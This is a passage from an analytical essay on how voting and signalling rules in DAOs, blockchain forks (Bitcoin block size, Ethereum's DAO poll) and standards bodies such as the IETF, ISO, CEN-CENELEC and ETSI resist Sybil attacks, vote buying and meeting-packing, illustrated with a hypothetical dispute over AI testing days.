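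These calculations describe a hypothetical change of rule, not recorded attacks, and they assume that honest voters would keep their tokens in the same accounts. If honest holders split their balances as efficiently as the attacker, the attacker would again need as many tokens as all of them combined. The square-root rule would then work like token-weighted voting, except that everyone would pay fees. People who didn't split their tokens, because they didn't know how or thought it dishonest, would lose influence to those who did.

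A shortage of tokens for sale would do little to stop the attack. About half of the $74,900 goes on fees, so the attacker needs only about $37,000 of tokens. If an automated pool held $1 million of tokens and $1 million of ether, the purchase would push up the price under the constant-product formula and add about 4 per cent to the cost of the tokens. In a pool a tenth of that size, the attacker would still pay only about $22,000 extra. Buying $302.6 million of tokens from either pool would be impossible.

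A quorum, or minimum level of participation, could help if the DAO counted it in tokens. If the DAO counted square-root votes, the attacker's own accounts would meet the quorum. A quorum that counted only tokens in favour would be much harder to meet, because the attacker holds so few. But if tokens against the proposal also counted, opponents who voted could help the attacker reach the quorum.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might prompt more honest holders to vote. They cite research finding that only about 5 per cent of circulating tokens are used in a typical vote. If the holders of the rest also voted and had similar balances, honest votes would rise twentyfold and the Uniswap attack would cost about $1.5 million. It would cost more if the new voters had smaller balances, since those get more votes per token. This would be a substantial improvement, but full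 turnout is unrealistic, and the attack would still cost less than 1 per cent of the original $302.6 million.

### Fees, holding periods, identity checks and a second chamber

Higher account fees are a weak defence because the cost of reaching a given number of votes rises only with the square root of the fee. Quadrupling the fee only doubles the cost of the Uniswap attack. For the attack to cost $302.6 million, the fee would have to be more than $4 million per account.

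In the testing-days example, fees would help developer A. Even if only A had to pay, a fee would need to be about 5.7 tokens per account to stop A from getting a majority by splitting its tokens between accounts. But the body can't tell which accounts belong to A, so it would have to charge everyone. Auditor D, university E and the two campaign groups couldn't afford to vote. After paying for one account each, A would have 7.4 votes and developers B and C would have 6.5 between them, so A would win without splitting its tokens.

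A fee that rose with each additional account would be more effective, but the body would need to know who owned which accounts. Refundable deposits tie up an attacker's money, but the body can't confiscate one for cheating unless it can show that two accounts have the same owner.

Some DAOs require people to hold tokens for a minimum period before voting, or give more weight to tokens that have stayed in one account for longer. This can stop someone from borrowing tokens just before a vote, but a patient attacker can fund its accounts months in advance. At an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, holding $37,000 of tokens for six months costs about $900. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe a proposal by Tamai and Kasahara (2024) to combine quadratic voting with tokens that holders lock, which is meant to make collusion harder. But a lock doesn't in itself penalise splitting, because an attacker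 can lock tokens in many accounts as easily as in one.

Identity checks address the problem directly, since a square-root rule restrains large holders if each person has only one account. Bennett and colleagues point out that this works only if getting more credentials costs more than the attack is worth. The price of a false or borrowed credential is added to the cost of each account. If each credential cost $10, the Uniswap attack would cost about $450,000, six times as much as before but still far below $302.6 million. A small committee is more exposed, because developer A needs only two extra names and could use two genuine subsidiaries.

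Genuine voters can also sell their votes. The LessWrong discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* quotes Buterin's warning that the scheme would then become one dollar, one vote. He proposes a ballot so secret that voters can't prove how they voted, but this wouldn't stop A's subsidiaries from following A's instructions.

Bennett and colleagues favour combining square-root voting with another safeguard. For example, a proposal might have to pass both a square-root vote and an ordinary token-weighted one. An outsider could win the square-root vote cheaply by splitting its tokens across many accounts, but would still have to buy enough tokens to win the token-weighted vote. Alternatively, a proposal might have to pass the square-root vote and have the support of a minimum number of verified people.

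Either safeguard would make it harder to force a change through, but developer A wants to prevent a change. With 60 per cent of the tokens, A could use a single account to block any increase in testing days in the token-weighted vote. If the body required support from verified people instead, A could still block an increase in the square-root vote by splitting its tokens among three companies.

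## What do public signals of support reveal?

The rules discussed so far all apply to binding votes. A standards body can also look at signalling, in which stakeholders publicly show a position, through what they say or do, before or outside a binding vote, or when no vote is held. Some signals take money or effort to send, and others take neither. How much the body learns from a signal depends on how much money or effort it would take to fake and what the faker would gain.

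### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can verify it and lying carries no direct penalty, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something relevant and a receiver who hears the sender's message, then makes a decision that affects both.

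Suppose a developer knows how many days evaluators would need to find a particular fault. The standards body knows only that the number is between 0 and 120, with every value equally likely, and it wants to allow exactly that long. The developer always wants 10 days fewer. If the body believed whatever figure it heard, the developer would understate the number by 10. If the body added 10 to correct for this, the developer would understate it by 20, so no exact figure would be credible.

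A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether the number is above or below 80, and the body picks the middle of that range, which is 100 days or 40. If the true number is 80, the developer wants 70, which is equally far from 40 and 100. It prefers 40 if the true number is lower and 100 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, free communication always takes this form. The sender reveals only which range contains the truth, and can distinguish more ranges when its interests are closer to the receiver's. A developer that wanted only 2 days fewer than necessary could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted 30 days fewer, nothing it said would be informative. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4*, a sender can reveal everything if its interests are identical to the receiver's, but its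 messages are uninformative if their interests are directly opposed.

Stakeholders in a standards dispute often want very different outcomes, so a standards body shouldn't rely on claims they lose nothing by making for details such as the exact cost of a longer test. It may still be able to believe them about which side they are on.

### Signals with a price

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) asked how an employer could recognise productive applicants before hiring them. In his model, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but an employer can still use it to identify productive applicants if they find it easier to acquire than others do. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would respond to the wages on offer in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from their qualifications.

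The same reasoning applies to support for a standard. Suppose a body wants to know which developers really intend to give outside evaluators access. A reputation for supporting outside testing is worth $100,000 to any developer, and the body counts developers as supporters only after they host a pilot. Each day of the pilot costs an insincere developer $10,000 but a sincere one $5,000, because the sincere developer would set up most of the necessary systems anyway.

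| Length of pilot | Sincere developer's net gain | Insincere developer's net gain | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $75,000 | $50,000 | Both |
| 15 days | $25,000 | −$50,000 | Only the sincere |
| 25 days | −$25,000 | −$150,000 | Neither |

Any pilot longer than 10 days and shorter than 20 separates the sincere developer from the insincere one. A longer pilot within that range gives the body no more information but takes more of the sincere developer's time. Spence found the same waste in his model, where employers could demand more education than they needed to tell the applicants apart.

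The standards body has to know these costs and benefits to choose the right pilot length, and it usually can't verify them. For example, if a large insincere developer valued the reputation at $200,000, it would gain $50,000 by hosting the 15-day pilot.

A signal that costs everyone the same can also be informative if people differ in how much they stand to gain. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) discusses earlier work by Austen-Smith and Banks, who found that letting senders destroy money can allow them to communicate in ways that talk alone does not. People who care more about the outcome will generally destroy more, but so will richer people, so the signal is hard to interpret when budgets are very unequal.

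Spence also points out that signalling costs take the place of a reputation for honesty among people who rarely deal with each other. Committee members who expect to meet for years can damage their reputations by lying, even when a statement takes no money or effort to make, while someone using an anonymous account has much less to lose.

### A dispute over one number

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose ledger grows by one block of transactions roughly every ten minutes. Its users argued for years about block size, the amount of data in a block. For most of the dispute, the software allowed at most one megabyte. At 500 bytes per transaction, that is 2,000 transactions per block, or about three a second. Supporters of larger blocks wanted more and cheaper transactions. Opponents feared that ordinary users could no longer afford to check the ledger themselves.

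Miners compete to add blocks by solving a computational puzzle, and earn new coins when they succeed. A node is a computer that checks each block against the rules and rejects any block that breaks them. A fork is a change to those rules, or the split in the ledger that can result. In *Abstimmungen in der öffentlichen Blockchain*, Marsalek (2018) distinguishes soft forks, which tighten the rules, from hard forks, which loosen them. Older software still accepts new blocks after a soft fork but may reject them after a hard fork, so a hard fork can divide the ledger in two unless nearly everyone upgrades. Directly raising the block size limit requires a hard fork.

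Nobody had a list of Bitcoin's members, and the participants didn't agree on who should decide. In a 2013 exchange on the developers' mailing list, Melvin Carvalho described Bitcoin's philosophy as one computer processor, one vote, which would put miners in charge. Pieter Wuille, another developer, called this a misconception because miners decide only the order of valid transactions, while every node checks the rules for itself. If all the miners awarded themselves extra coins, everyone else would ignore their blocks.

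### Counting silence as a vote

Carvalho and Wuille were responding to Dillon's *Proposal* (2013), which suggested letting coin holders set the block size limit. Each holder would name a size, and the limit would be the median, weighted by the value of the coins. Dillon chose the median over the mean to guard against exaggeration. Miners could already make smaller blocks, so they would need proof of the vote only to exceed the existing limit.

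Coins whose owners didn't vote would count as phantom votes for the existing limit, so an increase would need support from more than half of the total weight of all coins, whether or not their owners voted. In the testing-days example with equal votes, suppose E, F and G submit their ideals and the other four stay silent. Their votes count for 10 days, so the result stays at 10. If auditor D also votes, the result is 45 days.

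Some coins can never vote because their owners have lost the keys. To stop these coins from blocking every change, Dillon reduced the weight of a vote, including a silent one, once it was more than a year old. A four-year-old vote would count for a quarter. Suppose 60 per cent of coins have been silent for four years, 30 per cent have recently voted for eight megabytes, and the other 10 per cent are recent but silent. The old coins count for 15 instead of 60, so the total is 55 and the 30 votes for larger blocks are a majority. Without the discount, the limit would stay at one megabyte.

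Dillon also wanted changes to happen slowly. The limit would be a rolling median over the previous year, and the status quo would move once a year to the midpoint of the old limit and the new one. If voters raised the limit from one megabyte to two, not voting would then count as a vote for 1.5 megabytes. An increase would therefore gradually reverse if people stopped voting for it.

In the replies to Dillon, the developer Peter Todd thought this was probably as close to a fair vote as Bitcoin would ever get. Alan Reiner doubted that large holders would take part, because they would not want to take their keys out of secure storage to sign a vote. Under a rule that treats silence as opposition, a holder who favoured larger blocks but stayed away for safety would count as opposing them. In response, Todd suggested giving coins a separate key that could only vote.

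Dillon conceded that miners could demand a particular vote before processing a transaction. Hacking Distributed later argued that many methods of buying votes on a blockchain could also be used to coerce voters. Dillon's proposal would at least have defined an electorate and a default. Bitcoin never adopted it, so participants had to interpret several less formal signals.

| Signal | What it costs | Whom it counts |
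|---|---|---|
| Signing a message | A little time | Whoever controls the coins |
| Locking coins | Use of the coins until the lock ends | Holders who can spare them |
| Marking a block | Almost nothing once the miner has made the block | Miners, in proportion to computing power |
| Running a node | A computer or a rented server | Anyone, once for each visible node |

### Signed messages and locked coins

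Bitcoinocracy was a website that published statements for coin holders to support or oppose. A voter added "I believe that" or "I doubt that" to the statement and signed it with the private key for their coins, which proved that they controlled them. The site then weighted each answer by the balance.

A vote on Bitcoinocracy did not prove that the voter owned the coins behind it. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *This Is HODL.voting*, the developer Nadav Ivgi objected that exchanges could vote with their customers' deposits. He also thought free votes encouraged people to answer without studying the question and made them cheap to bribe. The poll was not binding, and it is hard to tell what its totals predicted. By late 2018, according to Marsalek, Bitcoinocracy was polling holders of Bitcoin Cash, a currency that had split from Bitcoin over this dispute. By then, many people on the other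 side had left its electorate.

Ivgi built HODL.voting to require more commitment from voters. A voter had to lock up coins for a chosen period, and the weight of the vote was the number of coins multiplied by the length of the lock. Ten coins locked for 30 days would count as much as one coin locked for 300. An exchange would find it risky to vote with customers' deposits because customers might want their money back before the lock ended. The website could misreport the total, but anyone could recount the votes from the ledger.

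Voters who lock their coins for a short time lose little interest, and the bigger loss is the chance to sell. That matters little to people who meant to keep their coins anyway, whether or not they care about block size. It matters most to people who want to be able to sell if the side they oppose wins, and they may care a great deal about block size. A lock is therefore better evidence of how long voters plan to hold their coins than of how sincerely they hold their opinion. HODL.voting only reached an early version on Bitcoin's test network, so it was never used for a real decision.

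Todd had instead suggested weighting votes by past holding time, multiplying the number of coins a voter moves by the number of days since those coins last moved. Some DAOs similarly favour tokens that have stayed in one account for longer. Marsalek found no sign that anyone had used Todd's version.

### Miners and nodes

Miners can signal by setting a particular bit in each block they produce. Under Bitcoin's usual procedure for soft forks at the time, a change took effect if at least 1,916 of the 2,016 blocks (95 per cent) in a period of about two weeks carried the signal. The high threshold reduced the risk of a split, but it also let miners with a little more than 5 per cent of the computing power stop a change.

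Mining a block is expensive, so nobody can cheaply fake the computing power of thousands of miners. But a block costs the same to mine whether or not it signals support, so the expense gives miners no reason to signal sincerely. Most miners also work through pools, whose operators usually choose the signal for everyone in the pool.

Marsalek notes that developers disagreed about whether they had ever meant the signal as a vote, since it could instead show only that a miner was ready to enforce the new rules. The signal was also doubtful evidence of readiness. In July 2015, within hours of a soft fork passing the 95 per cent threshold, miners who weren't fully checking blocks had built on one that broke the new rules. Many miners also expressed no view, and the great majority of blocks between early 2015 and late 2017 carried no vote on block size.

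Anyone can run a node, so node counts seem to include ordinary users. But websites can count only the nodes they can reach, and one person can run hundreds on rented servers. In 2015 the makers of Bitcoin XT, a rival version of the software, wanted to allow eight-megabyte blocks. Opponents released a program called NotBitcoinXT, which identified itself to the network as XT but kept the old limit, so a rise in the number of XT nodes could have come from supporters or opponents of the larger blocks.

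Nodes also differ greatly in importance. If a large exchange's node rejects a block, miners can't sell the coins from that block there. A node that nobody uses for payments can reject the same block without anyone noticing. Counting nodes treats the two alike, and weighting them by the payments they handle would require figures that their operators could invent.

### How the dispute ended

In late 2016 miners began signalling whether they supported SegWit, a soft fork that rearranged transaction data so that each block could hold more. For months fewer than half of blocks carried a signal of support. In May 2017 a group of companies and miners, with more than 80 per cent of the computing power between them, agreed in New York to adopt SegWit and then double the block size limit through a hard fork. Other users instead installed software that, from 1 August, would reject any block without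 a SegWit signal.

By late July nearly every block carried the signal, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. Many miners had probably withheld their support to bargain for larger blocks and then gave it to avoid a split, since they are unlikely to have changed their minds about the technology within a few weeks. The New York agreement and the users' deadline both came shortly before the change, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The low signalling figures from the spring were a poor forecast of what miners would do by the end of the summer.

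A group that wanted larger blocks rejected this outcome and launched Bitcoin Cash on 1 August, with a block size limit of eight megabytes.

The other half of the New York agreement, doubling the limit, failed. During the autumn well over 80 per cent of blocks signalled support for it, but many users and developers refused to run the necessary software. The organisers cancelled the change on 8 November because they hadn't built enough agreement. Traders on the exchange Bitfinex had forecast the outcome better than the block signals had. Futures for the coin with the doubled limit sold there for well under half the price of futures for the existing one. The market was small and a wealthy campaigner could have moved it, but they would have lost money if they were wrong about the outcome.

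Node counts became a campaign tool again in 2025. Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, planned to relax its default limit on the extra data that a node will pass on within a transaction. Opponents switched to another program, Bitcoin Knots, whose share of visible nodes rose from a few per cent at most to around a fifth. Core's developers released the change in October anyway. The protest was easy to ignore because the setting affected only which transactions a node passed on. A Knots node would still accept a block that contained the disputed transactions.

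Some opponents then drafted a soft fork under which nodes would reject such blocks, with a signalling threshold of 55 per cent. This is much easier to reach than 95 per cent, but miners with almost half of the computing power could still oppose the new rules when they began, which would make a split more likely.

### Ethereum's coin poll

Ethereum used a coin poll for a decision that it carried out within days. In June 2016 an attacker found that the investment fund The DAO updated a user's balance only after paying out, so a user could withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker took about $60 million of ether, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). Reversing the theft required a hard fork.

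In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that no single body, including the foundation, could decide whether to fork. The foundation would let a CarbonVote poll of ether holders determine the default setting in Geth, its node software. Voting cost only a small transaction fee, and the poll weighted each account's vote by the ether it held.

More than 85 per cent of the votes supported the fork, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022). The fork followed on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether into a contract that would repay investors. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85 per cent of miners had joined the fork.

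The two percentages match closely, but the miners' behaviour can't serve as an independent check on the poll, because the poll helped to bring about the result it seemed to predict. Anyone who updated Geth and left the setting alone would follow the winning side. In the Bitcoin debate, Carvalho had guessed that about 80 per cent of people adopt a new default.

Turnout in the poll was 4.5 per cent, so the winning side held only about 4 per cent of all ether. About 82 million ether existed at the time, so the fork moved roughly three times as much ether as the voters held. Holders had little time to vote, because the count took place about a day after Wilcke's announcement. People who had lost money in The DAO also had an unusually strong reason to take part. The poll may have reflected what most holders wanted, but its low turnout gives little assurance of that.

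Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, opposed the fork but argued that, if one was to be considered, a coin vote should decide it automatically. He doubted that anyone could tell whether an ordinary online poll was rigged, and thought that an official software release with the fork built in would be persuasive at best and coercive at worst. A binding vote would limit developers' influence by leaving the outcome to coin holders, but developers would still choose the procedure, which can determine the result. For example, under Dillon's rule that silent coins count for the status quo, a turnout of 4.5 per cent could not have approved the fork unless nearly all the silent coins were very old, and Ethereum was only a year old.

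Aragon is less concerned about low turnout, arguing that a poll can represent a group if organisers use it consistently and the group accepts it as legitimate. A single hurried poll is hard to defend on those grounds. Aragon's suggestion that exchanges, developers and other groups each hold their own surveys with non-transferable tokens is more useful here, because decision-makers could see which groups objected. Gitcoin's *Carbonvote 2.0* describes a later version of the polling system that can count either ether or people. A body that published both totals would at least learn when large and small holders disagreed, provided it could check that the people counted were real.

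### Refusing to adopt

Some ether holders and miners rejected the fork and kept following the old rules. Their version, Ethereum Classic, still exists. The poll had suggested that they were a minority, but it could not show how many of them would accept the result.

Refusal is harder to fake than a vote because it has continuing costs. A miner who stays on the losing side of a split earns coins that may be worth very little, and a business that stays there can't trade with most of its former customers. Ordinary holders don't have to choose immediately, because when a ledger splits they own coins on both sides and can keep both or sell the one they like less. Prices then reflect which version people are willing to pay for, though each person's influence is again proportional to their wealth.

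Members may profit from leaving, which makes their exit weaker evidence of dissatisfaction. In September 2023 members who disliked how Nouns DAO was spending its money used a rule that let them leave for a new DAO with their share of the treasury. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reports that holders of more than half of the tokens left, taking over $27 million with them. One longtime member had expected 30 to 40 per cent of the treasury to go. The new DAO's treasury then fell from 16,750 ether to 7,700 within three days as members cashed out. Some observers called the exit a vote of no confidence in the founders, but many of those who left evidently preferred the money to either DAO, and might have left a well-run one on the same terms.

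A standards body also learns who will really refuse only after it has chosen a standard, when changing course is hard. The Bitcoin users who set the 1 August deadline partly avoided this problem. Their software would have rejected miners' blocks automatically, which made their threat more credible than a statement. They could still have uninstalled it before the deadline, however.

Bitcoin and Ethereum both survived their splits, although Wuille had warned in 2013 that a deliberate split into two incompatible versions would be suicide for Bitcoin. But if a standard is meant to make products work together, a split defeats part of that purpose even when both sides survive.

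In the testing-days example, equal votes produce a standard of 45 days. If developers A and B refuse to follow it, the standard covers only developer C, which has about a tenth of the three developers' combined budget. At 20 days, B would have no reason to refuse, and the standard would cover more than a third of that budget even without A. The body might get more testing overall by choosing 20 days, but it would first have to judge whether B would really refuse 45. Bitcoin's nodes check every block, so everyone can see who has broken the rules, but a developer could announce that it accepted the 45 days and then give evaluators only 20. The body would find out only if the evaluators were free to say so.

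## How do standards bodies weigh positions they cannot check?

Formal standards bodies have always had to make decisions without knowing what participants really want, so they check something easier to observe, such as the reasons people give, the country they represent or the size of their company.

### Objections instead of votes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet. Anyone can take part in a working group by joining its mailing list. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the IETF has participants but no members, so it would be nearly impossible to work out who should get a vote. The IETF instead decides by rough consensus, which a working group's chair declares when the group has considered and answered every objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied.

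Resnick suggests that a chair ask who can't live with option A, and why. Asking whether everyone likes A will draw complaints, because any engineering choice disappoints somebody. The group then examines each reason. It may change the design, or it may convince the objector that the problem is a matter of taste. If neither happens, the group can still decide that the drawback is worth accepting. The chair then judges whether the group understood the issue when it made that decision, and announces the remaining objection and the group's answer to it. Anyone with a different objection can still raise it.

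At meetings, chairs sometimes ask supporters of each option to hum. Suppose a few people hum loudly for A and many hum half-heartedly for B. B is more popular, but some people may see serious problems with it, so the chair might start by asking for objections to A. The hum only determines where the discussion begins, and some groups have tossed a coin instead. Resnick warns that the order and wording of the questions can change the result, and that people may hum along with the crowd.

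The number of people on each side doesn't by itself determine whether there is consensus. If 100 people call a protocol ready but nobody answers the five who point out that it will congest the network, there is no consensus. In Resnick's opposite case, a handful of experts agree on a design, but one of them is unhappy with it. That expert recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages supporting his alternative. If the chair asks each of them for new information and receives none, the chair may declare rough consensus despite all 100, although Resnick calls this probably the hardest decision a chair could face.

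This makes packing a meeting much less useful, because repeating an argument gives it no extra weight. The steel producers' 230 recruits would have achieved little under this method, and a Sybil attack would fail for the same reason. The defence is weaker if the false participants can argue. Resnick's recruits had nothing to add when the chair questioned them, but a language model could now write each of them a different, plausible technical reply, and the group would have to address every one.

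Unlike ISO and IEC's test of sustained opposition, this method isn't meant to reward persistence. Resnick thinks a group must answer a serious objection even if the person who raised it has given up or left. Two camps also can't resolve their objections by agreeing to drop both.

The method gives the chair a lot of power. Suppose the chair in the testing-days example proposes giving evaluators 45 days. Campaign groups F and G want more but would accept it, while developer A says that it would delay its releases too much. If the chair decides that the group has answered A's objection, the standard becomes 45 days. Otherwise it stays at 10. A's budget and shell companies don't affect the result, but it depends on one person's judgement.

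Participants who think a chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal to the area director who supervises the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), and in some cases to the Internet Architecture Board. Resnick thinks a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal, but his document is advice and doesn't change the IETF's rules. According to an official guide from 1998, 51 per cent support is not rough consensus and 99 per cent is better than rough. These percentages encourage chairs to count supporters.

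### A dispute over encryption keys

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol protects most web traffic. Two computers that use it must first agree on a secret key. The usual method for doing this relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Many systems now combine that method with ML-KEM, a newer one that the US standards institute NIST published in 2024. An attacker must break both parts of this hybrid to read the traffic. In 2025 the TLS working group considered a draft that would use ML-KEM alone.

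The chairs asked on 1 April whether the group should adopt the draft as a project, and two weeks later announced that it had consensus to do so. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected that the draft had no elliptic-curve backup to limit the damage if ML-KEM failed, and that it gave no engineering reason for leaving one out. A participant who signed as dadrian (2025) replied in *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* that Bernstein seemed to want a veto.

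The group then argued about how many participants were on each side, though in Resnick's view the count shouldn't have decided anything. In the *WG Adoption Call* thread, Thomas Bellebaum counted 22 in favour and 7 against. The area director, Paul Wouters, later listed 23 as in favour, 6 as against and one, Bellebaum, as ambivalent.

Wouters also replied to the objections, saying that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that the IETF still allowed elliptic curves on their own, and that hybrids added some complexity. He thought the case against publication rested more on personal opinions about risk and trust than on facts everyone shared. On his cr.yp.to blog (2025), Bernstein complained that nobody could tell from this review what Wouters meant by consensus. He argued that due process, a legal requirement for standards organisations, includes making clear which procedure applies. On 31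 October, the IESG (2025) answered his second appeal over the adoption, without Wouters taking part. None of Bernstein's appeals stopped the draft.

The chairs held three "last calls" on publishing the draft. After the first, Salowey (2025) reported for the chairs in *WG Last Call* that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, many others wanted changes, and a small, vocal number wanted no document at all. The draft would have won a plurality vote, but the chairs found no consensus and sent it back, mainly so that the author could add reasons for preferring a hybrid.

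The third call opened in June 2026. By then the group had agreed to recommend a hybrid, not ML-KEM alone, in the public registry of TLS options (Salowey, 2026, *WG Last Call*). It had also banned reusing keys across connections. The chairs asked whether the group should publish a document on standalone ML-KEM, and asked participants not to discuss the subject further because most arguments had come up many times. That request is understandable after more than a year, but it makes the call resemble the sort of closing poll that Resnick warns against.

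Some people outside the IETF's TLS working group treated its decision on a draft as a ballot. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Lee (2026) announced when "the vote" would close and argued against the draft, noting that a hybrid adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. One participant replied that the chairs could ignore dozens of people who joined in July only to object. Another found nothing in IETF policy that ranks participants in an open forum. In the same thread, Gutmann (2026) argued that the IETF votes, whatever it calls the process, and that both sides had tried to stack this vote.

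The chairs declared rough consensus to publish on 19 July. The consultant Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that Salowey acknowledged that raw counts don't establish rough consensus, and put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. An official at the European Commission asked for the numbers and the method behind them. Salowey replied that the messages were public, that rough consensus has no specific threshold, and that the chairs would not publish a more detailed analysis.

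Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer but criticises the chairs for giving a fraction without explaining it. The criticism seems fair. The missing reasons matter more than the missing numbers because anyone can recount the public messages, but outsiders cannot tell whom the chairs regarded as experts or why they thought the group had answered each objection. The cryptographer Tanja Lange had written two weeks earlier that none of her concerns had been addressed.

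The procedure improved the draft. One earlier critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, wrote that the new version had resolved his technical objections, and after the last call the author added a warning about random numbers in response to a point from Jacob Appelbaum. No critic claimed that ML-KEM was already broken, but critics and supporters disagreed about how much protection to keep against a flaw that nobody had found. Discussion can clarify such a disagreement without resolving it, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. The chairs therefore had to weigh preferences as well as engineering when they decided whether a cautious minority should hold up everyone else.

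The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) opened the draft to comments from the whole IETF on 30 July, ahead of the IESG's own decision.

### One vote per country

ISO avoids the problem of an open electorate by giving one vote to each country's national standards body. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Participating members are national bodies that have agreed to work and vote on a committee's projects. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.

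Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, also vote by country, but give large countries more weight. CENELEC deals with electrical standards and CEN with most other subjects. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the chair of a technical committee first looks for consensus on a draft. If the chair can't find it, a majority of the committee's national members can send the draft forward, but the committee must record any sustained opposition. National bodies then have 12 weeks to comment and vote. The committee considers the comments, and in most cases a final eight-week vote follows. Anyone who votes against the draft at that stage must explain why.

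A CEN standard needs 55 per cent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries that voted. If all 34 members vote and 20 support a draft, it gets 59 per cent of the votes and passes the first test. It still fails the second if those 20 countries have only 60 per cent of the population.

The draft can still pass, because CEN then separately counts the votes of the "Blue-type" members, which are the national bodies of the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. The other five members are from the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. The result of the second count depends on which countries make up the 20.

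| The 20 supporters | Share of Blue-type votes | Share of Blue-type population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Blue-type | 69% | 83% | Passes |
| 15 Blue-type and the five others | 52% | 45% | Fails |

A standard that passes the first count binds every member, including those that voted against it. One that passes only the second count binds the Blue-type members and any others that voted for it. Bound members must adopt the standard nationally, normally within six months, and withdraw conflicting national standards. A member that loses a vote can therefore still be bound by the result, whereas an IETF participant who loses an argument can ignore the resulting document.

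The Blue-type members have even more control when the European Commission has requested the standard. CEN then always does both counts. If the results differ and the technical board can't resolve the difference, the Blue-type members decide. This affects joint committees such as the European one on AI, where each country has a single delegation.

CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes cast and 71 per cent of weighted votes. The weights rise in steps from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Malta has about 15 times as many votes per person as Germany. The weights add up to 412, so if everyone votes, opponents need 120 to block a draft on the first count. Four of the five largest countries have 116 between them and could block it with any other member except Iceland or Malta, much as a small token holder can decide a vote when the large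 holders fall just short.

CEN-CENELEC also prohibit formal discussion of a document in official meetings while members are voting on it. This may make tactical voting slightly harder, since members learn less about how close the result will be, but they can still talk privately.

National voting makes false names almost useless, because nobody can invent a country. CEN can also check its population figures, which come from the World Bank. But a country's vote depends on how its standards body reached a position, and other members have to take that on trust. The annulled Swedish ballot on OOXML was supposed to decide Sweden's national vote.

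### The vote on Microsoft's document format

ISO and IEC put OOXML through a fast-track procedure, in which national bodies vote on a standard that another organisation has already finished. Ecma International, an industry association, had approved OOXML in 2006. Opponents argued that there was already an ISO standard for office documents, the OpenDocument format, and that Microsoft's specification of about 6,000 pages was too long to review properly in five months.

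In the weeks before the vote closed in September 2007, 11 countries became participating members of the responsible joint committee, raising the number from 30 to 41. The new members included Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta and Pakistan. Countries did not have to show any expertise to become participating members. Nine of the 11 voted for the format, one voted against and one abstained.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
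|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Participating members in favour, without the 11 newcomers | 8 of 22 (36%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| All national bodies against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

Microsoft's document format failed both approval tests in 2007 and passed both in 2008. Critics said the newly participating countries had joined because of Microsoft's lobbying. Microsoft acknowledged encouraging countries and partners to take part, but said that wider participation was good for standards and that its competitor IBM was campaigning against the format around the world. Both companies did lobby, but a country whose government uses Microsoft's software also has a genuine interest in how that software stores documents.

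The format fell short in 2007 even with the newcomers' support, and it would have passed without them in 2008. The result changed mainly because seven established members, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Norway, switched from no to yes after Ecma proposed changes to the text. Critics doubted that national bodies had examined those changes properly. At a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, delegates had to consider just over 1,000 proposed responses to their comments. They ran out of time and settled most of the responses in a written ballot without discussion.

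Norway's switch was particularly controversial. The chairman of its committee, Steve Pepper, protested that 80 per cent of the committee had opposed it. Standards Norway's staff had made the decision because the committee couldn't reach consensus. An IETF chair can also overrule a majority, but is supposed to explain how the group answered the majority's objections. Other countries received only a yes from Norway. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed against the way ISO and IEC had handled the process. The two organisations' management boards declined to take the appeals further, and ISO published the standard in November 2008.

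### Turnover and balance

Companies, universities and public bodies join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly and vote individually on most of its technical specifications. A company's fee and votes depend on its turnover in electronic communications, so the largest companies have dozens of times as many votes as the smallest. If members can't reach consensus, a proposal needs 71 per cent of the weighted votes. National delegations decide on European standards, and since 2023 EU rules have allowed only national standards bodies to make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests.

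If the budget weights in the testing-days example were ETSI votes, developer A's 60 per cent would not be enough to pass anything, but A could still keep the standard at 10 days because the other six have only 40 per cent between them. ETSI's weights have an advantage over tokens because a company can't borrow turnover for a week before a vote. But the weights stop rising above a certain turnover, so the largest groups have a reason to join through several subsidiaries unless ETSI counts those together.

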